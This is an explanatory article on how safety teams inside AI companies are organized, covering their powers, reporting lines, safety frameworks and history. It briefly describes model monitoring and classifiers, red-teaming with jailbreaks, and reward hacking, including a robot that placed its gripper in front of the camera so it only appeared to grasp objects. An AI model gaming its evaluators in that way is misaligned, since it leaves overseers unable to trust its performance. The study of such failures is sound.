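# Safety teams inside AI companies: organization, authority and independence

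## What safety teams do and what powers they can hold

AI safety teams are groups within AI companies whose main task is to reduce the harm the companies' models could do. The largest are at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Some members run experiments on how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, while others check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Others close the accounts of people who use a chatbot for fraud, or protect the files that make up the model from theft.

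Safety teams work for the company whose products they judge. That company decides whether a model is safe enough to launch, and it gains revenue, users and a lead over its rivals when it launches one. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Safety work also uses computing power, and OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run them.

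Outsiders have only begun to check these judgments. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules in an unregulated market. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit corporation, they required its directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed on safety measures with the White House, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The AI companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of that month.

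### The kinds of safety work

| Work | What it receives | What it produces | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Models in training and finished models | Training methods, tests of behavior, tools for reading a model's internal activity | Mainly during training |
| Tests for dangerous abilities (preparedness) | A model, finished or not, and scenarios of severe harm | A finding on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold | During training and before release |
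| Red-teaming | A model with its safeguards switched on | Successful attacks, for others to repair | Before release, and again afterwards |
| Trust and safety | Expert advice, user traffic, signs of abuse | Usage rules, detectors, warnings, bans | At every stage, most heavily after release |
| Model behavior policy | Expert advice, examples of bad answers | A description of how the model should act | Before and during training |
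| Security | Information on threats and intrusions | Access controls, isolation, logs | Throughout |
| Safety governance | Findings from all the other groups | Rules, launch recommendations, public reports | Before each major decision |

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue their developers' goals. At OpenAI in 2026, this included training models to be honest about what they have done and improving how well reward models, which score a model's behavior in training, catch unsafe conduct. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model works inside, and Anthropic's *Research* overview describes this work as a foundation for safety. OpenAI applies this knowledge in its monitoring, which begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

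Preparedness staff (OpenAI has a team of that name) start from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm, and set a capability threshold at which that harm becomes a serious prospect. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify known routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, testing starts with automated tests, which take relatively few resources and measure proxies for the dangerous capability. A low score helps rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so staff then turn to attacks by human experts, consultations and resource-intensive outside evaluations. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting may reveal more capability.

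On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the unreleased model that became GPT-6 Astra. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had enough evidence to conclude that the model had this ability, a finding that requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. It released the model two days later. The accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) lists the added protections. They include an alignment test that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff may use it, so this kind of test now comes well before any launch.

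Red-teamers attack their own company's model to find its faults. Many of their attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI used people inside and outside the company as well as automated attackers, and it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that the fixes still worked. Team names don't reliably show which teams do this work. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, studies what models can do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operation, which is mostly preparedness work.

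Trust and safety staff deal with people who misuse a product. Anthropic calls this work Safeguards, and OpenAI (2025) has called it platform safety. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's tests of a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer. The tests, run before launch, showed that spammers could exploit the tool, so the team built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for abusive accounts. After a launch, classifiers (versions of Claude that each look for one type of violation) monitor conversations as they happen. They can trigger extra instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a few cases they can stop the reply. Some abuse is visible only across many exchanges, since a single message in an influence campaign may look innocent, so the team also summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for patterns.

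A usage policy sets rules for customers, while a model behavior policy describes how the model itself should act. Anthropic's Safeguards staff worked on model behavior with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organization, and passed what they learned about conversations on self-harm to the training team, so that Claude would respond with care instead of refusing to talk.

Security staff's top priority is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access and requires approval from several people. In 2026 the job widened, because models that are good at hacking must also be contained. After an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever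 they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually resumed the work under tighter isolation.

Safety governance staff write the rules, collect the findings and present them to decision-makers. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, does much of this work. The officer approves relevant training and release decisions, checks major contracts against the company's safety policy and receives reports of violations.

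### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

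These documents began as voluntary promises, and California has since given them legal force. Under Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Companies have revised their frameworks. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI maintains two documents,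 its Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union.

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and describing the safeguards. In California, a system card can also serve as the report the law requires at launch. Large developers must summarize in that report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Developers continue to edit the cards after publishing them. OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's card twice in the month the model was released, once to add results from updated alignment tests and once to cover a new line of always-on agents.

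System cards accompany releases, so they work poorly for models that a company uses only internally. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but these stay confidential. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover its public models together, along with any internal model that the company judges could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than the models in earlier reports. They automatically include any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

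### Advice, delay and veto

Advisory power is the right to give advice before someone else decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, has this power under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The group can recommend a release, further testing or stronger protections, and the company's leaders then accept or reject the recommendation. Advice can still influence decisions, especially when someone else learns that the leaders rejected it. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions.

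A power to delay holds up a decision or an activity until stated conditions hold. For example, when OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. They can therefore stop the work while still in doubt, whereas an adviser would have to persuade someone to stop it. Even a short delay can take up much of the time between model releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a month's delay uses up more than a quarter of the usual interval.

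A veto permanently stops a decision, and those who want the decision cannot override it. In one situation, Anthropic's policy gives a veto to both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the trust. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Safety staff draft the report but have no such veto. The trust's veto is also limited, because the board can amend the policy after only consulting the trust.

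### Five questions about independence

A team's power over decisions is only part of its independence, which is the degree to which its jobs, budget, information and findings are safe from the people whose work it judges. Five questions bring out the rest:

1. Who can hire and dismiss the team?
2. Who sets its budget?
3. What information can it see?
4. What can it stop?
5. Whom may it tell?

At large companies in other industries, internal auditors, who check whether the company's own controls work, typically report directly to the board, which gives them some protection from being dismissed by the managers they inspect. Safety teams often lack that protection, and an executive with the power to reorganize the company can weaken a team without overruling any of its findings. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In July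 2026 its head of safety was reportedly leaving, and one executive was to take charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team that same month. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

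A safety team's budget includes compute (access to the chips on which models run) as well as salaries, because the team has to run models to test them. Many projects were idle while OpenAI was moving its research into more secure environments in August 2026, and the company gave priority to safety and alignment work. This helped the safety teams, but the decision was up to the company.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to information. The most basic is structural information, meaning policies and organization charts. Procedural information covers internal reports and the design of controls, operational information includes staff interviews and incident records, and technical information means logs, code and test results. A reviewer who has only the policies can confirm that a rule exists but has little way of knowing whether anyone follows it.

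Safety teams' powers differ in which decisions they cover as well as in how strong they are. A team might be able to delay a public release but have no say over a training run, or over the internal use of a model that the company never sells.

California's law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with authority to fix the problem, but the protection does not extend to reports to journalists or the public. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.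 Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic has gone further by promising in writing not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

The same team can have some of these protections and lack others, because different people grant them and some conflict with each other. Safety staff who work inside a product group may see everything but report to the manager whose launch they are assessing. The outside reviewers provided for in Anthropic's policy may have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete Risk Report and can publish their disagreements with it, but they cannot stop anything. The trust has a veto in some cases and can ask for an outside review, but it depends largely on briefings and reports that the company prepares.

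Access to information is the hardest of these powers to reconcile with independence from management. Reviewers judge better when they see more technical material, but the risk of a leak also grows. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the most sensitive checks in-house, where doubts about independence are strongest. Gomez and colleagues favor a compromise in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and varies their access with the sensitivity of the material.

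## How dedicated safety teams began, 2014 to 2022

### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

DeepMind, a London laboratory, set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program able to do intellectual work as well as people. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms meant to keep the laboratory separate from Google, which promised as part of the deal to set up an ethics board.

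For years outsiders knew almost nothing about this board. In 2019, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies had signed before the sale. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that came to exist. Hodson heard this from one person familiar with the deal, and another source said that DeepMind's three founders all sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer questions about the agreement. If the account is right, the founders had won strong power over a future technology, but the reported terms did not cover DeepMind's research and products at the time.

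Meanwhile DeepMind depended on Google's money, losing £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019. Its founders spent years asking for more independence, and at one point they proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all it had invested. The talks ended in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarizes. The Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work.

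DeepMind responded publicly that it had explored various structures and still had "operational autonomy". The Journal did not report what had become of the 2014 board. The founders kept asking for a new structure, which suggests they did not think the old contract protected them enough. The laboratory has since moved closer to its owner. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind chief executive in August 2026, and engineers there told Fortune (2026) that it was losing some of its independence.

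### The first technical safety teams

The ethics board was a matter of contracts and control, whereas technical safety work inside companies grew from a research agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out that agenda two years after the sale. Its six authors worked at Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper dealt with accidents, cases in which a designer has a certain objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected.

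"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. In other cases the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often, since the robot can't ask the staff about every object it might throw away. This is the problem of scalable oversight. Even a robot with the right objective can do damage while it learns, for instance by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (the problem of safe exploration), and habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

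Much of the public debate at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios invited speculation, so they picked problems on which researchers could run experiments immediately. This made safety look like ordinary machine learning research, which probably helped it find a place in company laboratories. It also narrowed the field. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, fairness, security and policy but left it out of their paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with failures of real systems and concludes that the categories fit many of those failures, but that a fuller explanation has to include the social setting in which people use a system.

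DeepMind had a safety group by about this time. Business Insider could not establish when it had started, but reported that it had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to human survival. Leike was also an associate of an institute led by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had popularized the fear of machines that outsmart people. So the group drew some of its staff from circles that worried about the scenarios *Concrete Problems* had set aside.

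By June 2017 OpenAI also had a safety team, and it published a joint experiment with DeepMind. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the experiment for DeepMind in *Learning through human feedback*, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented it as typical of its own team's work. A program began by acting at random in a game or simulation. From time to time a person watched two clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to estimate what people would approve of, and the first program trained on the estimates.

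A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The method was meant to avoid writing a formula for a good backflip, because reward hacking starts when such a formula is slightly wrong. But the program learned to please the person judging it, which was a weakness of the method. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp them. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to see.

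### OpenAI's safety staff and the founding of Anthropic

When OpenAI, originally a nonprofit, created a for-profit arm in March 2019, it described its roughly 100 employees as working on capabilities, safety and policy. Safety work was spread over several groups. Paul Christiano led work on alignment, Chris Olah worked on interpretability, and Jack Clark ran policy. Daniela Amodei became vice president of safety and policy. Her brother Dario, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, was vice president of research, so someone with a safety background was also in charge of building more capable models.

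Safety and policy concerns affected at least one release in this period. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because people might use it to produce deceptive material at scale. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the complete model that November. OpenAI had published no rule requiring such a delay or giving safety staff the right to impose one.

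In December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. It also put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, a change meant to integrate research, product and safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called safety a company-wide priority and a key part of Murati's role. The arrangement could bring safety staff closer to the products, but it also placed safety under the executive responsible for releasing them, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the model behind its first commercial service.

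More people left than the announcement implied. Commenters in the online forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* listed Clark, Olah, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and several others. Most of them went on to Anthropic, which the Amodeis and their colleagues founded in 2021. Christiano left separately and set up the Alignment Research Center, where METR later began as a project.

The founders have mostly described the split as a difference over how to do research. In a March 2022 interview quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Daniela Amodei said they wanted to bring the group together for a "focused kind of research bet" on steerable, interpretable and reliable AI. According to Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei wanted to build a model people could trust more. He said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that making them larger would not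 alone make them safe.

In a press report that Matuschak also quotes, two people familiar with the split traced it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the Microsoft deal was not the reason, and pointed out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3. The accounts conflict on whether the deal was a cause, but none describes a safety team that tried and failed to stop a particular launch. Anthropic's founders wanted to set the direction of a whole company and judged that they could do this better outside OpenAI.

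After the departures, one commenter in the forum thread wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI. Another replied that Leike, who had been at DeepMind, had recently joined to lead the company's alignment team. In January 2022 members of that team published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained with human judgments much as in the 2017 experiment. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers.

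The alignment team changed what OpenAI sold without relying on formal power, because its method made the product better as well as safer. When these goals conflict, a good training method gives a safety team much less leverage.

### Responsible-AI and ethics teams

Teams mostly called "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" formed in other parts of the large technology companies to work on subjects that *Concrete Problems* left out, such as fairness and privacy. They dealt with systems already in use, such as face recognition, advertising and news feeds, and their staff often came from different fields than alignment researchers did.

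Microsoft founded an AI ethics committee in 2018, according to a 2019 article in The Verge, and added an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write company-wide rules. In June 2022 it published a standard for its product teams and announced that it would retire tools that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2021 that Facebook's Responsible AI team concentrated on bias in algorithms and had no mandate from the company's leaders to tackle misinformation, where a fix might have reduced the time people spent on the site. Facebook, by then called Meta, broke up a separate Responsible Innovation team in September 2022.

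Google published principles for AI in 2018 and tried twice to bring in outsiders. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) describes the shorter attempt, an eight-member external council that was to meet four times in 2019 to discuss questions such as military uses of AI. Google cancelled it after just over a week amid controversy over several members.

The other attempt began at DeepMind, whose co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set up an independent panel of prominent people in British health care and technology to review the laboratory's work with hospitals. Such review was clearly needed, because Britain's information commissioner found that one partner hospital had broken the law in handling patient data. Google moved this health work into its own division and disbanded the London panel in April 2019 after disagreements about the panel's effectiveness, as Slashdot's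 *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* relays from the Wall Street Journal. In both cases, the company that created the review body could disband it.

Ben Wagner, an academic The Verge interviewed that spring, thought most corporate ethics principles lacked any institution to enforce them. He said companies could agree that an issue was important and carry on as before.

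### The Google Ethical AI dispute

Google's Ethical AI team soon tested how far an internal group could criticize the company's own technology. Margaret Mitchell founded the team and led it with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for showing that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It covered the energy used in training, the prejudices in text collected from the internet, and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was building such models and already used them in its search engine.

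That November a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff in an email that the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks. He wrote that the reviewers found it ignored relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google identify everyone consulted in the review. Google refused and, in Dean's words, accepted her decision to resign.

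Gebru said she had not resigned. By her account, she had offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused her conditions, but the company ended her employment immediately on December 2, 2020. She said Google fired her over an email to a group of women colleagues and their allies, in which she criticized its handling of the paper and its efforts on diversity. In its message ending her employment, Google called parts of that email inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. She also objected that she could hear the criticism of her paper only when her manager read it aloud from a confidential document. Some colleagues added that Google often did not enforce the two-week rule, and that reviewers normally looked for sensitive company information, not for gaps in the literature.

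More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologized that it had led some staff to question their place at the company, but he did not concede that Google had dismissed her.

Mitchell lost access to her Google account in January 2021, after she reportedly used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google fired her on February 19. Google said she broke its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and speak up about Gebru's firing. That same week, Google put the executive Marian Croak in charge of its responsible-AI research. Dean told staff that the company would change how it reviewed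 papers and how it handled some departures, but Google did not publish the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's case.

The public evidence does not show whether the reviewers objected mainly to the scholarship or to the conclusions. The two sides disagree less about the team's independence than their dispute suggests. Both describe managers who kept the reviewers' names from the authors, and who could order the team to withdraw research on a technology the company was selling and end a team leader's employment within days. The paper was published in March 2021, with Gebru among its authors and Mitchell under a thinly disguised pseudonym.

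### What the teams could decide by late 2022

By late 2022, technical safety teams could largely choose their own research problems, and their managers usually let them publish the results. Ethics teams reviewed products, wrote guidelines and sometimes persuaded a company to drop a feature. Both kinds of team could only advise on releases, and no frontier developer had yet published a safety framework. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had trained the model with a later version of the feedback method that its first safety team helped invent, but it had published no rule giving its alignment team a vote on the launch.

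## Whom safety leaders report to

Much of a safety leader's power, or lack of it, comes from their reporting line, the chain of managers above them up to the chief executive or the board. At OpenAI, for example, the managers of the alignment researchers whose methods went into ChatGPT could overrule them without breaking any published rule. A safety leader's direct manager sets their goals, writes the review that decides their pay, approves new staff and allocates computing power. That manager also hears bad news first, and can ask for more tests or a milder draft before anyone else learns of a problem.

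The reporting line also determines who settles a dispute. Suppose a safety leader wants three more weeks of tests on a model due out in ten days, and the launch team objects. The dispute goes up to the first manager both sides share. If both work for the head of research, that person decides, and the chief executive may never hear of the disagreement. If the safety leader reports directly to the chief executive, the chief executive decides.

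Reporting lines matter more because safety tests often don't give clear answers. Google DeepMind says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and that it wants its measures to balance safety with innovation. Two competent people can interpret the same results differently, and the more senior one usually prevails.

### Five places to put a safety leader

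| The leader answers to | Who settles a dispute over a launch | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | The chief executive | Equal rank with the heads of research and product | Depends on one busy person's interest |
| The head of research | The head of research | Early sight of models and a say in training | No second opinion from outside research |
| The head of product or engineering | That same head | Knowledge of launch plans, quick repairs | The manager also owns the launch date |
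| The head of legal or policy | Usually the chief executive | No launch targets to meet | Daily contact with the people building models |
| The board | The directors, if the leader goes to them | Some protection from managers | Everyday influence |

The value of reporting to the chief executive depends on who has the job, even though that line looks strongest on an organization chart. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind after running it for sixteen years, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over running it (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). DeepMind's safety staff therefore had a new person at the top, whose job had been to build models, before anyone changed their own reporting lines.

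A safety team that reports to the head of research can get the access it needs to do good work. InstructGPT came out of that kind of close relationship between safety and research. But the head of research is also responsible for the company's progress, and can end a dispute before anyone else hears of it. OpenAI reportedly moved toward this arrangement in July 2026, when it put one executive in charge of both research and safety.

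Safety staff who report to a product or engineering head learn of launch plans early and can get a fault fixed in days, but their boss is also accountable for launching on time. Meta adopted this structure in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group building its generative AI products.

A safety leader can report to the legal or policy department. Lawyers and policy staff have no launch target, and product managers tend to listen when a lawyer calls a plan illegal. California gave these departments more influence when it made safety frameworks binding. The frameworks must cover internal governance practices as well as tests and security measures (Mayer Brown, 2025), though the law lets each company choose who is in charge. The drawback is that these departments exist to protect the company. Policy staff also lobby, and a finding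 that a model is dangerous is awkward for a department that is asking lawmakers for lighter rules.

Reporting directly to the board protects a safety leader, as it does an internal auditor, mainly when the directors have a say in the leader's appointment and dismissal. Without that, the leader may speak to the directors a few times a year, complain about a manager, and then go back to working for that manager. Directors also work part-time and see mostly what managers prepare for them.

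### Google and Google DeepMind

Google has tried several of these placements in under three years. At the start of 2024, a small team called Responsible Innovation was its main internal reviewer of AI ethics, checking projects against Google's AI principles. The team worked in the compliance office of the global affairs division, which handles legal and policy matters. That January, the team lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, four people familiar with the changes told Wired (*Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*). A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

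In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the move was meant to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility staff to its central Trust and Safety team, and it promised that the changes would make accountability clearer.

Google, by contrast, planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in a reorganization in early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The fullest account comes from Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who reviewed the internal email announcing the move. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which relays her account, says the team tests whether Google's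 models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Part of the team's work is therefore preparedness, which OpenAI and Anthropic assign to technical staff.

Team members told their managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building (Gemini is Google's main family of models). Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

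The testers who worried about their independence wanted to stay with the developers they were judging. Global affairs is formally more independent, since nobody there has to ship Gemini, but that is of little use to a tester who learns of a new model late or gets only the version the developers choose to share. The new managers also have interests of their own, because global affairs runs the company's lobbying. Google argues, with some force, that its models go into many products and that a team inside DeepMind is badly placed to follow all of them. Much depends on whether the testers kept their access to models in training, which an organization chart does not show.

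Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February, says that a Launch Review forum inside DeepMind formally approves model releases, while central risk reviews and other forums cover the applications built on those models. It doesn't name the forum's members or give a voting rule. Since September, some of the people who test for weapons risks have worked outside DeepMind, while the forum that uses such findings was inside it, at least in February.

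Two councils also advised DeepMind before the reorganization. As of March 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. It evaluated research, projects and collaborations against Google's principles and advised the teams doing the work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led an AGI Safety Council concerned with extreme risks from future systems.

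Under the February 2025 version of Google's safety framework, bodies such as these two councils would review and approve the response plan when a model reached a warning threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version added a one-paragraph governance section that names no executive or council. It refers to responsibilities allocated "across all levels of the organization" and to legal, compliance and safety reviews. Elsewhere, the document leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which can let a model go to a small group of trusted testers without the full assessment of dangerous abilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, called the update an improvement overall but the governance section thin. The vaguer wording lets Google reorganize without amending its framework, but outsiders can no longer use the framework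 to check whether the right people approved a plan.

The closest thing to a line to the board is the AGI Futures Council, which includes senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council makes recommendations to the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks. Directors can hear about safety there, but the managers whose decisions may be in question are also present.

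Staff without a seat on any of these bodies have to rely on personal contacts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes opposing the company's AI deal with the Pentagon internally. He raised it with Jeff Dean, then chief scientist, over lunch, considered messaging the chief executive when nobody responded, and proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated. Google signed the deal. This is one side's account and concerns a contract, not a dangerous ability in a model, but it shows how fragile an informal route is. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), so anyone who relied on him would now need another contact.

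### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law applies to roughly five to eight companies, and Meta and Microsoft are among them. Documents the companies issued in 2024 and 2025 show roughly how each divided authority, though later reorganizations may have changed the names and steps.

Microsoft had the most developed structure of the four. Its Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, was on the legal and corporate affairs side of the company. The office's standard for product teams, which led to the retirement of the emotion-reading tools, is an example of how a team outside engineering can bind engineers if it controls the rules they must follow. Brad Smith, the company's president and a lawyer, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, chaired the Responsible AI Council above the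 office, so neither the lawyers nor the engineers had the last word alone. For the most capable models, Microsoft's framework of February 2025 left the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates.

Amazon's framework, from the same month, was unusually specific about who had to be told if a model crossed a critical threshold. The testers had to report it to the senior vice president in charge of the team developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then had to approve the protective measures before deployment. The executive with the strongest interest in a launch therefore could not be the only one to know of a problem. This safeguard is easy to adopt and doesn't require changing whom anyone reports to.

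Meta's February 2025 framework gave the final review of risk assessments to senior decision-makers without naming them. That summer, Meta reorganized its AI work around Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, so a more precise description would soon have been out of date.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in a draft framework of February 2025. It planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each area of danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A named owner makes it easier to see who failed to act. But the draft did not give these owners a right to hold up a release, and an owner without that right may end up with the blame and little influence. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, which put another layer of management above whoever holds the role.

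### The executive posts

Companies announce safety posts by title, but a title is a poor guide to how much power the holder has. It helps to know whether they have staff and a budget, whether any decision needs their approval, and what else they are responsible for.

A head of safety usually has the largest staff but depends on others for computing power, the most expensive part of the budget. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in the summer of 2026, after Sandhini Agarwal, who had earlier led safety teams there, left in July. A head of preparedness has a narrower remit but more control over it, because a finding that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a written procedure. Even so, OpenAI moved its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other work after about nine months, and under its framework the company's leaders still make the decision.

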